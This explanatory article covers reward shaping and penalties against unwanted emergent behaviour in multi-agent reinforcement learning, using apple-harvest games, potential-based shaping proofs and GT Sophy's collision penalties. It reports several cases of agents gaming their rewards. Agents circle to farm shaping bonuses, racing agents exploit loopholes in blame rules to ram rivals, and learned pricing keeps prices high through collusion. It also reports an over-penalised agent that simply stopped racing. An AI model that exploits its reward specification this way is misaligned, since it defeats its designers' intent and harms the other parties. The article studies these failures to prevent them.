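# Reward and cost shaping against unwanted emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning: approaches and trade-offs

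## How learning agents fall into collective behaviour nobody wanted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts itself to take highly rewarded actions more often. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, such as a warehouse, a market or a simulated fishery. These groups often settle into behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, they jam doorways, knock rivals out of the game, deplete a shared resource or keep prices high. Designers can respond by changing the numbers the agents learn from. Adding positive or negative terms to the reward is called reward shaping, and a negative term whose weight the designer fixes is called a penalty.

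### A game with two agents

Two agents beside a patch of apples can each hold back or grab at each step. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does.

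An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. Training pushes the policy towards a high total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $s_t$ the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ the actions of all agents, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Discounting gives little weight to damage that arrives late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which Leibo and colleagues use by default, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of one received now, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%.

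Now suppose that grabbing thins the patch, so current choices affect later harvests. The example is then a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting in one changing environment, each with its own reward at every step. An agent usually sees only part of the state. Because the other agents are learning too, the environment it faces also changes as they change their behaviour.

In the one-step version, grabbing raises an agent's reward by 1 whatever the other agent does. It receives 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't grab, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. Both agents grabbing is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its policy alone, even though each receives 1 and would receive 3 if neither grabbed.

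That table gives each agent two reasons to grab, greed and fear. Greed means that an agent gains more by exploiting a partner who holds back than by holding back too. Fear means that being the only one to hold back is worse than grabbing together. The difference matters to a designer because, if fear is the only problem, mutual restraint is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to reach it. Greed gives them a reason to abandon restraint even after they reach it.

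### Policies that pass alone and fail together

A pattern of the whole group that does not follow from any one agent's policy taken alone is emergent behaviour. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define it formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a specification, a test that comes out true or false for a given behaviour, and let $\pi$ be the joint policy, meaning all the agents' policies running together. A property is emergent when

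$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The worrying case is the one in which every policy passes alone and the joint policy fails, as when two agents on their shortest routes meet in a doorway and neither gets through. (The formula also covers the happier reverse, a team that manages what its members cannot.)

Altmann and colleagues trace the failure to two approximations. First, the designer has a global aim $\mathcal{F}^*$, but an agent with a partial view cannot learn from it directly, so the designer writes an individual specification for each agent, mostly as a reward. Second, training produces policies that satisfy those specifications only most of the time. The second approximation is familiar throughout machine learning, but the first causes problems specific to groups. A reward for reaching one's own target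 contains no information about who should go through the door first, so even perfectly trained agents would lack it.

Sometimes the split loses nothing. A theorem restated in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) covers tasks that a team either completes or fails. If the individual tasks, run side by side, reproduce the team task exactly, and if the agents synchronise on every event they share, then the team succeeds exactly when each agent does its part. The team's chance of success $V$ then obeys

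$$\max\{0,\; V_1 + \dots + V_N - (N-1)\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min\{V_1, \dots, V_N\}$$

If two agents each succeed 90% of the time and the team needs both to succeed, the team's success rate is between 80% and 90%. With ten such agents, all of whom must succeed, it could be as low as zero. So even dividing a task cleanly among agents guarantees little when the group is large and each agent is slightly unreliable.

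Aims such as fairness or a lasting stock are even harder to divide. They depend on the whole history of an episode (one complete run of the game), and often nobody can judge them before it ends. Agents, however, need a signal at every step. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* that translating these aims into step-by-step rewards by hand is brittle, because small errors can produce unintended equilibria. They instead learn the reward from comparisons of outcomes.

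### Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the research on shared resources uses two simple grid games. The rules of one, Harvest, come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. An eaten apple may grow back, and its chance of doing so at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. Where none remain, nothing regrows until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent receives a reward or penalty for this, but the target misses apples and the shooter loses time.

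Later versions of the game differ, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made the beam impose a fine. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt the game for faster hardware and slowed regrowth.

| Version of Harvest | Regrowth chance per step with 1 apple nearby | 2 nearby | 3 or 4 nearby | 5 or more nearby | Effect of the beam |
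|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | Target leaves for 25 steps |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 5% | Target loses 50, user loses 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | Target respawns |

On the open map that Perolat and colleagues used, a single agent cannot remove all the apples but several together easily can, so depletion closely fits the definition of emergence. In the first of three training phases, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting. At the worst point, the stock was gone halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half of what it had collected when moving at random.

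From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to shoot one another. This left fewer agents in the game to eat at any moment, so the apples grew back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. Penalising the shooting and changing nothing else might well bring the famine back. The shooting was not ideal either, because late in training the Nash equilibrium was for all agents to shoot, while the group's average return was highest when seven of them did not.

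Agents in Harvest need to show restraint, but in Cleanup, the other game in the study by Hughes and colleagues, they need to do work. Apples grow in a field that depends on a river. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, until none grow at all. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent gets any reward until one leaves the field to clean the river, and cleaning itself gives no reward. In the version from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games, seven agents play and can use a beam to remove a rival for 50 steps, according to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025).

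Guo and colleagues found that fear plays a role in Harvest and greed in Cleanup. On their open Harvest map, one selfish agent is enough to severely reduce everyone's returns, because it eats the last apple of a patch. In their Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough agents do, an agent that stays in the field earns more than the cleaners. When each agent learned from its own apples alone, the returns were 67 in open Harvest and 0 in Cleanup. When all agents learned from a common reward, the returns were 420 and 970.

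### Four measures of how the group is doing

A single score would have hidden most of what happened in Harvest, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four. Let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward in an episode of $T$ steps with $N$ agents. Efficiency is the group's reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual index of inequality:

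$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i}$$

Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive. A group that strips the patch early scores low:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}[t \mid r^i_t > 0]$$

Peace measures how much of the time agents spend in play. With $I(o^i_t) = 1$ when agent $i$ is in a time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise,

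$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o^i_t)\right]}{NT}$$

Caftory and colleagues use this form, which gives a share between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues divide by $T$ alone, which gives the average number of agents in play.

Suppose two agents play for 100 steps. One collects 30 apples, at step 60 on average. The other collects 10, at step 40 on average, and sits out 25 steps. Then $U = 0.4$, $E = 1 - 40/160 = 0.75$, $S = 50$ and $P = 175/200 = 0.875$. Equality $E$ never reaches zero here, because even if one agent takes everything it equals $1/N$, or 0.5 for a pair. Fines can push an agent's return below zero, and then the equality formula loses its usual meaning.

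The measures can move in opposite directions. During the recovery in Harvest, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell. Guo and colleagues found that agents with strongly altruistic rewards left apples unpicked for others, which made the stock look healthy but lowered the collective return.

### Sorting the failures by cause

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. When designing rewards, it helps to divide conflict further into harm to a rival and harm to a shared resource.

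**Unawareness of others.** Agents may block each other, though none of them benefits, because neither their observations nor their rewards include other agents. Incompatible habits can also cause blocking. In an experiment in the survey, one language model was trained on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

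In **competition**, an agent gains when a rival loses. Leibo and colleagues trained two agents in Gathering, a game in which players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with two hits from a beam. Hitting a rival earned no reward, but the agents learned to use the beam often when apples were scarce or the removal lasted long, and less when apples were abundant. Ramming in simulated car racing is another example.

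**Free use of a shared resource.** An agent that eats the last apple keeps the whole apple, while all the agents lose the apples that would have grown later. Harvest, Cleanup and GovSim have this structure. GovSim is a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. According to the survey, the best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

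**Cooperation against outsiders.** The apple table can also be read as a pricing game, where holding back is a high price and grabbing is an undercut. If each seller answers an undercut by undercutting forever, a seller who undercuts once gains 1 now and loses 2 at every later step, a discounted loss of 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This threat keeps prices high without any agreement, at customers' expense. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, define collusion along these lines, as a gain over the Nash outcome that comes at a third party's expense and is sustained by retaliation. They assume from earlier experiments that learned policies contain such threats, but do not prove it.

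*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research in which learners given only their own payoff history reach prices above the competitive level. It also reports that in real local markets with two German petrol stations, margins rose by 28% once both stations set prices by software, while adoption by only one had no such effect. Most of the research concerns two sellers, however, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder to sustain among more.

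The cause affects the choice of remedy. *Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents fail to reach their own goals, from conflict or collusion, in which they reach them in ways that harm others. Better information or a shared convention may stop agents from blocking each other in a doorway, but it will do little to stop an agent that benefits from the harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such failures may grow worse as agents become more capable.

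### Where a designer can intervene

Designers can change the training signal only if they control training. According to the survey, doing so is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested developers build the agents. A single designer who controls training can intervene in three main places.

The most direct approach is to change the agent's own reward. In the apple table, a penalty above 1 on every grab makes holding back the better choice whatever the other agent does. A penalty can also apply to a pattern of behaviour. Sivachandran and Paleja subtract an amount that grows with the difference between how an agent acts after a rival defects and how it acts after the rival cooperates, so retaliating lowers the agent's reward.

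Alternatively, the designer leaves the reward alone and counts harm separately. A cost $c_i$ records each harmful act, and the agent maximises its reward subject to a cost limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi_i} V_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

If each grab has a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always grabs accumulates a total discounted cost of 100. A limit of 20 allows roughly one grab in five. The training algorithm can enforce the limit with a multiplier, which is a weight on the cost. The algorithm raises the multiplier while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

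Finally, the designer can make one agent's reward depend on what happens to others. Guo and colleagues test a scheme where each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In the apple table, an agent that grabs while the other holds back then gets $4s$, compared with 3 if both hold back. An agent that holds back while the other grabs gets $4(1-s)$, compared with 1 if both grab. Below $s = 3/4$, holding back therefore yields more whatever the other agent does. Sharing everything equally is not always best, because an agent that earns the same from everyone's work has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and it can idle without losing reward. In Cleanup, the common reward led to a return of 970, compared with 1,780 when another agent's apple was worth half as much as one's own.

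## What an added reward can and cannot change

Sometimes a designer adds reward only to speed up learning, and wants the agents to end up with the behaviour that the original reward already favours. Stopping agents from stripping a patch of apples is different because the original reward favours the unwanted behaviour. Potential-based shaping, the best-understood kind of added reward, is safe for speeding up learning because it leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot remove an unwanted equilibrium. Removing one requires a penalty that changes the game, and such a penalty can also change behaviour the designer meant to keep.

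### An added reward with the same total for every policy

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in that score to the agent's reward at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a patch of apples is either full, with a potential of 10, or thin, with a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the added rewards are:

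| What happens to the patch | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Full, then thin | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Full, stays full | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Thin, stays thin | 0 |
| Thin, then full | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |

Over time, this penalises stripping the patch no more than keeping it full, although the immediate penalty is larger. An agent that keeps the patch full loses 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that strips the patch at once loses 10 immediately and nothing afterwards if the patch stays bare. If it lets the patch regrow and keeps it full, it gains 9 one step later, worth 8.1 after discounting, but then loses 1 at every step, which also comes to 8.1 after discounting, so its total is still −10.

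The general case works the same way. Over $T$ steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it, so the potentials between the first and last states cancel. As $T$ grows, the first term on the right goes to zero, provided the potentials stay bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can affect it because it depends only on the starting state.

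This cancellation also means that an agent gains no extra reward by going round in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and rode in small circles without ever arriving. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. Agents could exploit the apple patch in the same way if the designer gave a reward of 9 for regrowth and no penalty for stripping. With both terms in place, stripping the patch and restoring it brings a penalty of 10 and a discounted reward of 8.1. The net penalty is 1.9, the same as for leaving the patch full for two steps.

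The guarantee can fail in games that end after a fixed number of steps. If the apple game stops after 10 steps, the term $\gamma^{10}\Phi(s_{10})$ is about 3.5 when the patch is full at the end and zero when it is thin, so the agents now have a reason to protect the patch. Setting the potential to zero at the final step restores the guarantee, as Forbes and colleagues explain.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

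Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to Markov games. If the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Shaping lowers the return of each of its policies by the same amount, so its best reply stays the same. Because this is true of every agent, the equilibria also stay the same, whether one agent receives the shaping or all of them do.

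Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove the converse. Any added reward that depends only on the states before and after a step, but is not potential-based, changes the equilibria of some game. In their three-state example, an agent can go from the first state to the third directly or by a detour through the second, and the other agents have no influence. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for the step from the first state to the second and nothing elsewhere, which no potential can produce. If the direct route earns 0.5 and the detour originally earns nothing, the agent should go direct, but the bonus raises the detour's reward to 1, so the agent takes it.

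This converse means that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, but other bonuses can still be harmless in particular games, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out. A designer who knows more about the environment has more options. For games without chance events, *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) proves that a designer can replace the reward altogether, as long as the new reward ranks each agent's possible histories in the same order as the old one. With chance events, a ranking is not enough, because choosing between gambles also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

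### Steering between equilibria

In the one-step apple game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to grab, and potential-based shaping cannot change that. The game always starts in the same state and ends after one step, so shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from the payoff of every outcome.

Shaping becomes useful when a game has several equilibria. Two robots at a doorway have at least two, since either can wait for the other. Repeated apple games can also have several, if agents remember past play and can threaten to retaliate. Devlin (2013) writes in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that shaped agents in such games may learn a different behaviour, but one from the same set they could have learned without the added reward.

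The added reward influences learning by changing how agents explore. Many simple learners keep a table of estimates of each action's long-run value in each state, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a shaped learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial estimates for each state $s$ are $\Phi(s)$ higher, as long as its choices depend only on the differences between estimates. Suppose the start of the one-step apple game has a potential of 10 and all estimates begin at 0. An agent that holds back and earns 3 moves its estimate for holding back towards 3 − 10 = −7. Its estimate for grabbing is still 0, so it tries that next. A high potential therefore makes a learner try more actions before it settles, and in a group, what one agent tries changes what all the others experience.

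Devlin and Kudenko cite two earlier applications in which potentials made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011) used shaping in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, to encourage players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates.

A larger football experiment shows how strongly an added reward can steer learning. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of 11 players who received a reward only when someone scored. Against a strong scripted opponent, several standard algorithms stopped improving after about 15 million steps. One player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or bunched up in a corner. The researchers then added a reward whose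 potential came from a model that compares pictures with text. The potential was higher when a picture of the pitch more closely matched an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". A second model chose a new instruction at intervals during training. With the added reward, the team avoided the dribbling pattern and won more often.

The content of the potential made a large difference. Ma and colleagues also tried a potential that scored positions on the pitch by how threatening they had been at the 2018 World Cup, and that team stopped improving too. Teams trained with one fixed instruction developed a marked style, such as shooting often when the instruction favoured attack. Against an easier opponent, the team trained with changing instructions again finished with the highest win rate, but it learned more slowly than three of the four alternatives. So shaping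 that leaves every equilibrium in place can still greatly change what agents do, partly because training often stalls before it reaches any equilibrium.

### Where practice departs from the proof

The theorem is about the game, and real training systems add complications of their own. One is that many of them update the potential as the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the equilibria survive if the system uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there:

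$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Potentials may then change at random and never settle, but each step must subtract the same potential value that the previous step used for that state. Suppose the potential of a full patch rises from 10 to 20 during the agent's first step. The added reward for that step is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the next step must subtract 20. If the program still subtracts 10, an agent that kept the patch full is left with an extra discounted reward of 9, so the shaping has changed the game.

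Bahrpeyma also warns that if the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its current value estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged process that includes the learner's internal state. The best policies in the original environment are then not guaranteed to stay the same.

Experience replay, in which an algorithm saves past steps and learns from them repeatedly, causes further trouble because the saved rewards come from old potentials. According to Bahrpeyma, updating only the arrival half of a saved reward breaks the cancellation. Updating both halves preserves it, but the agent then faces a new learning problem every time the potential changes. If the saved rewards are left alone, each training batch mixes rewards from many different potentials. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice does the least damage. In one recent method, a vision-language model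 supplies preferences for retraining the potential, and the program recomputes the saved rewards. Its developers claim that the guarantee holds, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this because their description does not make clear which halves the program updates.

Neural networks also weaken the theory's claim that adding a constant to every potential makes no difference in an endless game. Lowering both potentials of the patch by 10 makes them 0 when it is full and −10 when it is thin. Keeping the patch full now adds nothing to the reward, stripping it subtracts 9, and every later step beside a thin patch adds 1. Starting from a full patch, every policy still gets the same total from shaping, now zero. But an agent that has learned to predict only the next few steps sees quite different signals than before the shift. Bahrpeyma reports 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such shifts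 measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

An added reward can preserve the equilibria and still not help. Abboud and Gal trained groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents to reach a series of targets on a 20 × 20 grid, with obstacles on 30% of the cells. Agents received their accumulated reward only once every 20 steps. A potential based on grid distance to the target generally did worse than a reward that a neural network learned from ranked histories, especially in the larger groups, possibly because grid distance ignores obstacles and other agents. When agents received rewards at every step, the learned reward had no advantage.

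The learned reward had its own weakness because it only approximates the ranking that the theorem requires. When agents explored too little, they stepped back and forth to collect a small reward on every other move. Training the network on these repetitive histories then reinforced the habit. More exploration reduced the problem.

### A fine that changes the game

To remove a bad equilibrium, the designer has to give up the guarantee. Take the apple game again, but let an agent that grabs alone earn 5 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay as they were, and the designer now fines every grab by $p$. One agent's reward is then:

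| | Other holds back | Other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Grab | 5 − p | 1 − p |

Against an agent that grabs, grabbing pays as long as $p$ is below 1. Against one that holds back, it pays as long as $p$ is below 2. The fine therefore has three ranges:

| Fine | What the agents do in equilibrium | Harvest, before fines | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both grab | 1 and 1 | 2 |
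| Between 1 and 2 | One grabs, the other holds back | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Above 2 | Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 |

A fine of 0.9 doesn't change the outcome, although both agents incur it. A fine of 1.5 can more than double the group's harvest, but one agent then takes all of it. A designer who watched only the total might think the problem nearly solved. (There is also an equilibrium in which each agent grabs with probability $2 - p$. At $p = 1.5$, each harvests 2.25 on average.) A range of fines can produce the lopsided outcome because greed, worth 2 here, is larger than fear, worth 1.

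When fear is larger, a moderate fine can instead create a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. If grabbing alone earned 3.5, a fine of 0.75 would make both mutual restraint and mutual grabbing equilibria. An agent facing restraint would get 3 for holding back and 2.75 for grabbing, while an agent facing a grabber would get 0 for holding back and 0.25 for grabbing. Potential-based shaping might then help the agents reach the good equilibrium.

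A fine above 2 solves the original game, but it applies whenever agents grab. Suppose that on some days the apples are about to rot, so grabbing earns 4 and holding back earns 3, whatever the other agent does. Both agents should grab. A fine of 2.5 reduces the reward for grabbing to 1.5, so both hold back and each harvests 1 less than it could. A designer could limit the fine to days when apples are scarce, but would then have to measure scarcity correctly.

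Added rewards can go wrong in more ways in more complicated games. Bahrpeyma warns that arbitrary extra rewards for individual agents can encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions, and that agents may seem to learn faster only because the designer has changed the game. Designers also seldom know the payoffs well enough to calculate a threshold. They can instead use a multiplier to adjust the weight during training, or penalise agents for unequal outcomes, which can also deter grabbing in this game.

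### When the fine misses grabs and hits restraint

So far, every grab has brought a fine and nothing else has. Real detectors make mistakes. Let the fine fall on a grab with probability $d$ and on an agent that held back with probability $q$. An agent whose partner holds back now expects $5 - dp$ from grabbing and $3 - qp$ from holding back. Restraint by both is therefore stable only if

$$p\,(d - q) > 2$$

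With $d = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the fine must exceed 5. A designer who assumed perfect detection and chose a fine of 3 would create an effective difference of only 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which lands in the lopsided range. At the required fine of 5, agents that hold back also lose 0.5 each on average through false alarms. The table shows how quickly this loss grows when the detector finds half of all grabs:

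| False alarm rate q | Fine must exceed | Average loss to each restrained agent | Reward left from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | −5 |

Once false alarms are half as common as correct detections, restrained agents' reward falls to 1, the same as when both grabbed and there was no fine. If the fine is only a number used in training, each agent still harvests 3. But agents may find a way to avoid the false alarms. If they could also stay away from the patch, for a reward of 0 and no risk of a fine, they would do so in the last row, and nobody would harvest anything.

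A larger fine can make up for a detector that misses most grabs, as long as false alarms are rarer than correct detections. With $d = 0.05$ and $q = 0.01$, the fine must exceed 50, and restrained agents again lose about 0.5 each. But the detector now catches only one grab in 20, so an agent needs many more attempts to learn that grabbing lowers its expected reward. Reducing false alarms helps more directly. With $d = 0.5$, halving $q$ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the required fine from 5 to about 4.4 and the loss to each restrained agent from 0.5 to about 0.22.

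## Penalties for getting in another agent's way

In the apple game, false alarms could drive well-behaved agents away from the patch. The problem is worse in car racing, because racers touch by accident as well as on purpose, and an agent can most reliably avoid every collision by not racing. The main example here is GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to drive in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game. Its designers first made it too timid, then too aggressive, and finally good enough to beat some of the world's best players.

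### A driver that gave way

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward whose largest part is progress, measured in metres along the track since the last step, with ten steps a second. The agent is also penalised for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing grip. With progress as the main reward, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of passing, because it could collect large rewards without risking a crash. The researchers therefore added a passing reward, proportional to the ground gained on each nearby rival and negative when the rival gains ground. The negative part stops the agent from profiting by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking, but rewarding passing also gives the agent a reason to shove rivals.

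In human racing, judges called stewards review each shoving incident and can force a driver to slow down for a while. The rules are vague and allow some accidental contact. The game gave GT Sophy only a signal that it had touched another car, with no information about who was to blame. The agent's discount factor was also 0.9896 per step, so a loss that arrives 30 seconds after a collision counts for about 4% of an immediate one. To discourage ramming, the designers needed a penalty at the moment of contact.

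The first version of Sony AI's racing agent lost reward in any collision, even one a steward would have blamed on the other driver, so it had reason to keep its distance. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent sometimes braked needlessly near opponents or gave way when they approached. Human rivals could have exploited this by driving at it.

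To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round the track alone.

### Rules about blame, and the ways round them

One fix was to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused. The team considered training a classifier to predict which car was at fault, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead, it wrote rules by hand, based on the collisions it had and on conversations with stewards. The team tried several sets of rules, but with each set the agent still found ways to hit opponents without a penalty.

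For example, suppose a rule always blames the car behind. An agent could get half a length ahead and swerve across its rival's path, and the rival would be blamed for the crash. A better rule would cover that case but leave other loopholes.

Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, the newest agents raced against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. They crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that stewards would throw such agents out of the real event. Wurman and colleagues report that this aggression appeared as they tried to model blame more accurately. That is less odd than it sounds. A rule can judge nearly all ordinary collisions correctly and still fail, because training steers the agent towards the few that it judges wrongly. (General rules for dividing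 blame, which a later section covers, have to withstand the same search.)

### Three penalties added together

In the week that remained, the team changed the reward to include a small penalty for all contact and larger ones for the worst kinds. Let $c_i = 1$ if the agent touches opponent $i$ during a step and 0 otherwise. The any-collision penalty is

$$R_c = -\max_i c_i$$

so it is the same whether the agent touches one car or three. The rear-end penalty is

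$$R_r = -\sum_i c_i\, f_i\, \lVert v - v_i \rVert^2$$

where $f_i = 1$ if opponent $i$ is ahead, and $v$ and $v_i$ are the velocities of the two cars. Because of the square, running into a car at 10 metres per second faster than it is going costs 25 times as much as doing so at 2. Finally, the unsporting-collision penalty is

$$R_{uc} = -\max_i u_i$$

with $u_i = 1$ in three situations: the agent runs into the back of a car on a straight, it sideswipes one there, or it collides in a curve without having been hit from behind. The designers multiplied each term by a weight tuned by hand for each track and added the results to the rest of the reward. They used the unsporting-collision penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h. Raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent very timid.

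A later racing agent shows what such weights amount to. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, adapted GT Sophy's reward with weights of 1 for progress, 3 for ground gained on a rival, 6 for any contact and 0.5 for the squared speed difference in a collision. If distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, single steps earn the following:

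| Event in one step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Advance 8 m along the track (288 km/h) | +8 |
| Gain 1 m on a nearby rival | +3 |
| Touch a rival at equal speed | −6 |
| Hit a rival at a difference of 5 m/s | −6 − 12.5 = −18.5 |
| Hit a rival at a difference of 20 m/s | −6 − 200 = −206 |

A complete pass, from 40 metres behind a rival to 20 metres ahead, earns a reward of 180 before discounting. The penalty for a brief touch during the pass is small compared with that reward, while the penalty for a violent hit exceeds it. The weights therefore discourage contact without ruling it out.

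In the July event, the human team won by 86 points to 70. The agents incurred two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans incurred one infraction. After further changes to training, the agents won the October rematch by 104 to 52. At Sarthe, which had the most incidents, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. With so few incidents, one can conclude only that the agents' conduct was within the range that stewards accept, though probably not better than the humans'.

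The result also depended on how the team selected policies. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, which the team filtered by lap time, time off the track and collisions. A committee then watched videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. The start at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight bend, was still a problem. The team tried many variations of the reward and eventually used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one for the rest. The leading agent still collided with a human driver in that first bend, slid off the course and fell to last place, but it recovered to win the race.

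### Removing the penalties, and changing the opponents

To test which penalties mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent without some of them. Each version raced in teams of four against four copies of the October agent, in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. The researchers recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough guide to what stewards might penalise. One version kept the two narrower collision penalties but not the penalty for any collision, and another had no collision penalties. Both became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged both much too unsportsmanlike. The two narrower penalties were therefore not enough on their own.

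This penalty had made early agents timid, but it no longer did so. Sony AI says this is because the agent had become more skilled at driving near other cars and trained against better opponents.

Part of the gain in skill came from better information. In an early design, the agent sensed rivals with a fan of virtual rays that each measured the distance to the nearest car. The rays could miss a car between them, and the distances did not directly show a car's speed. An agent that cannot detect when the car ahead is braking can only avoid hitting it by staying well back. The final design listed the position, velocity and acceleration of up to seven cars ahead and seven behind. In a moment of side-by-side racing, the trained network's value estimates stayed high for driving straight on, even close to the other car, and fell steeply for turning into it.

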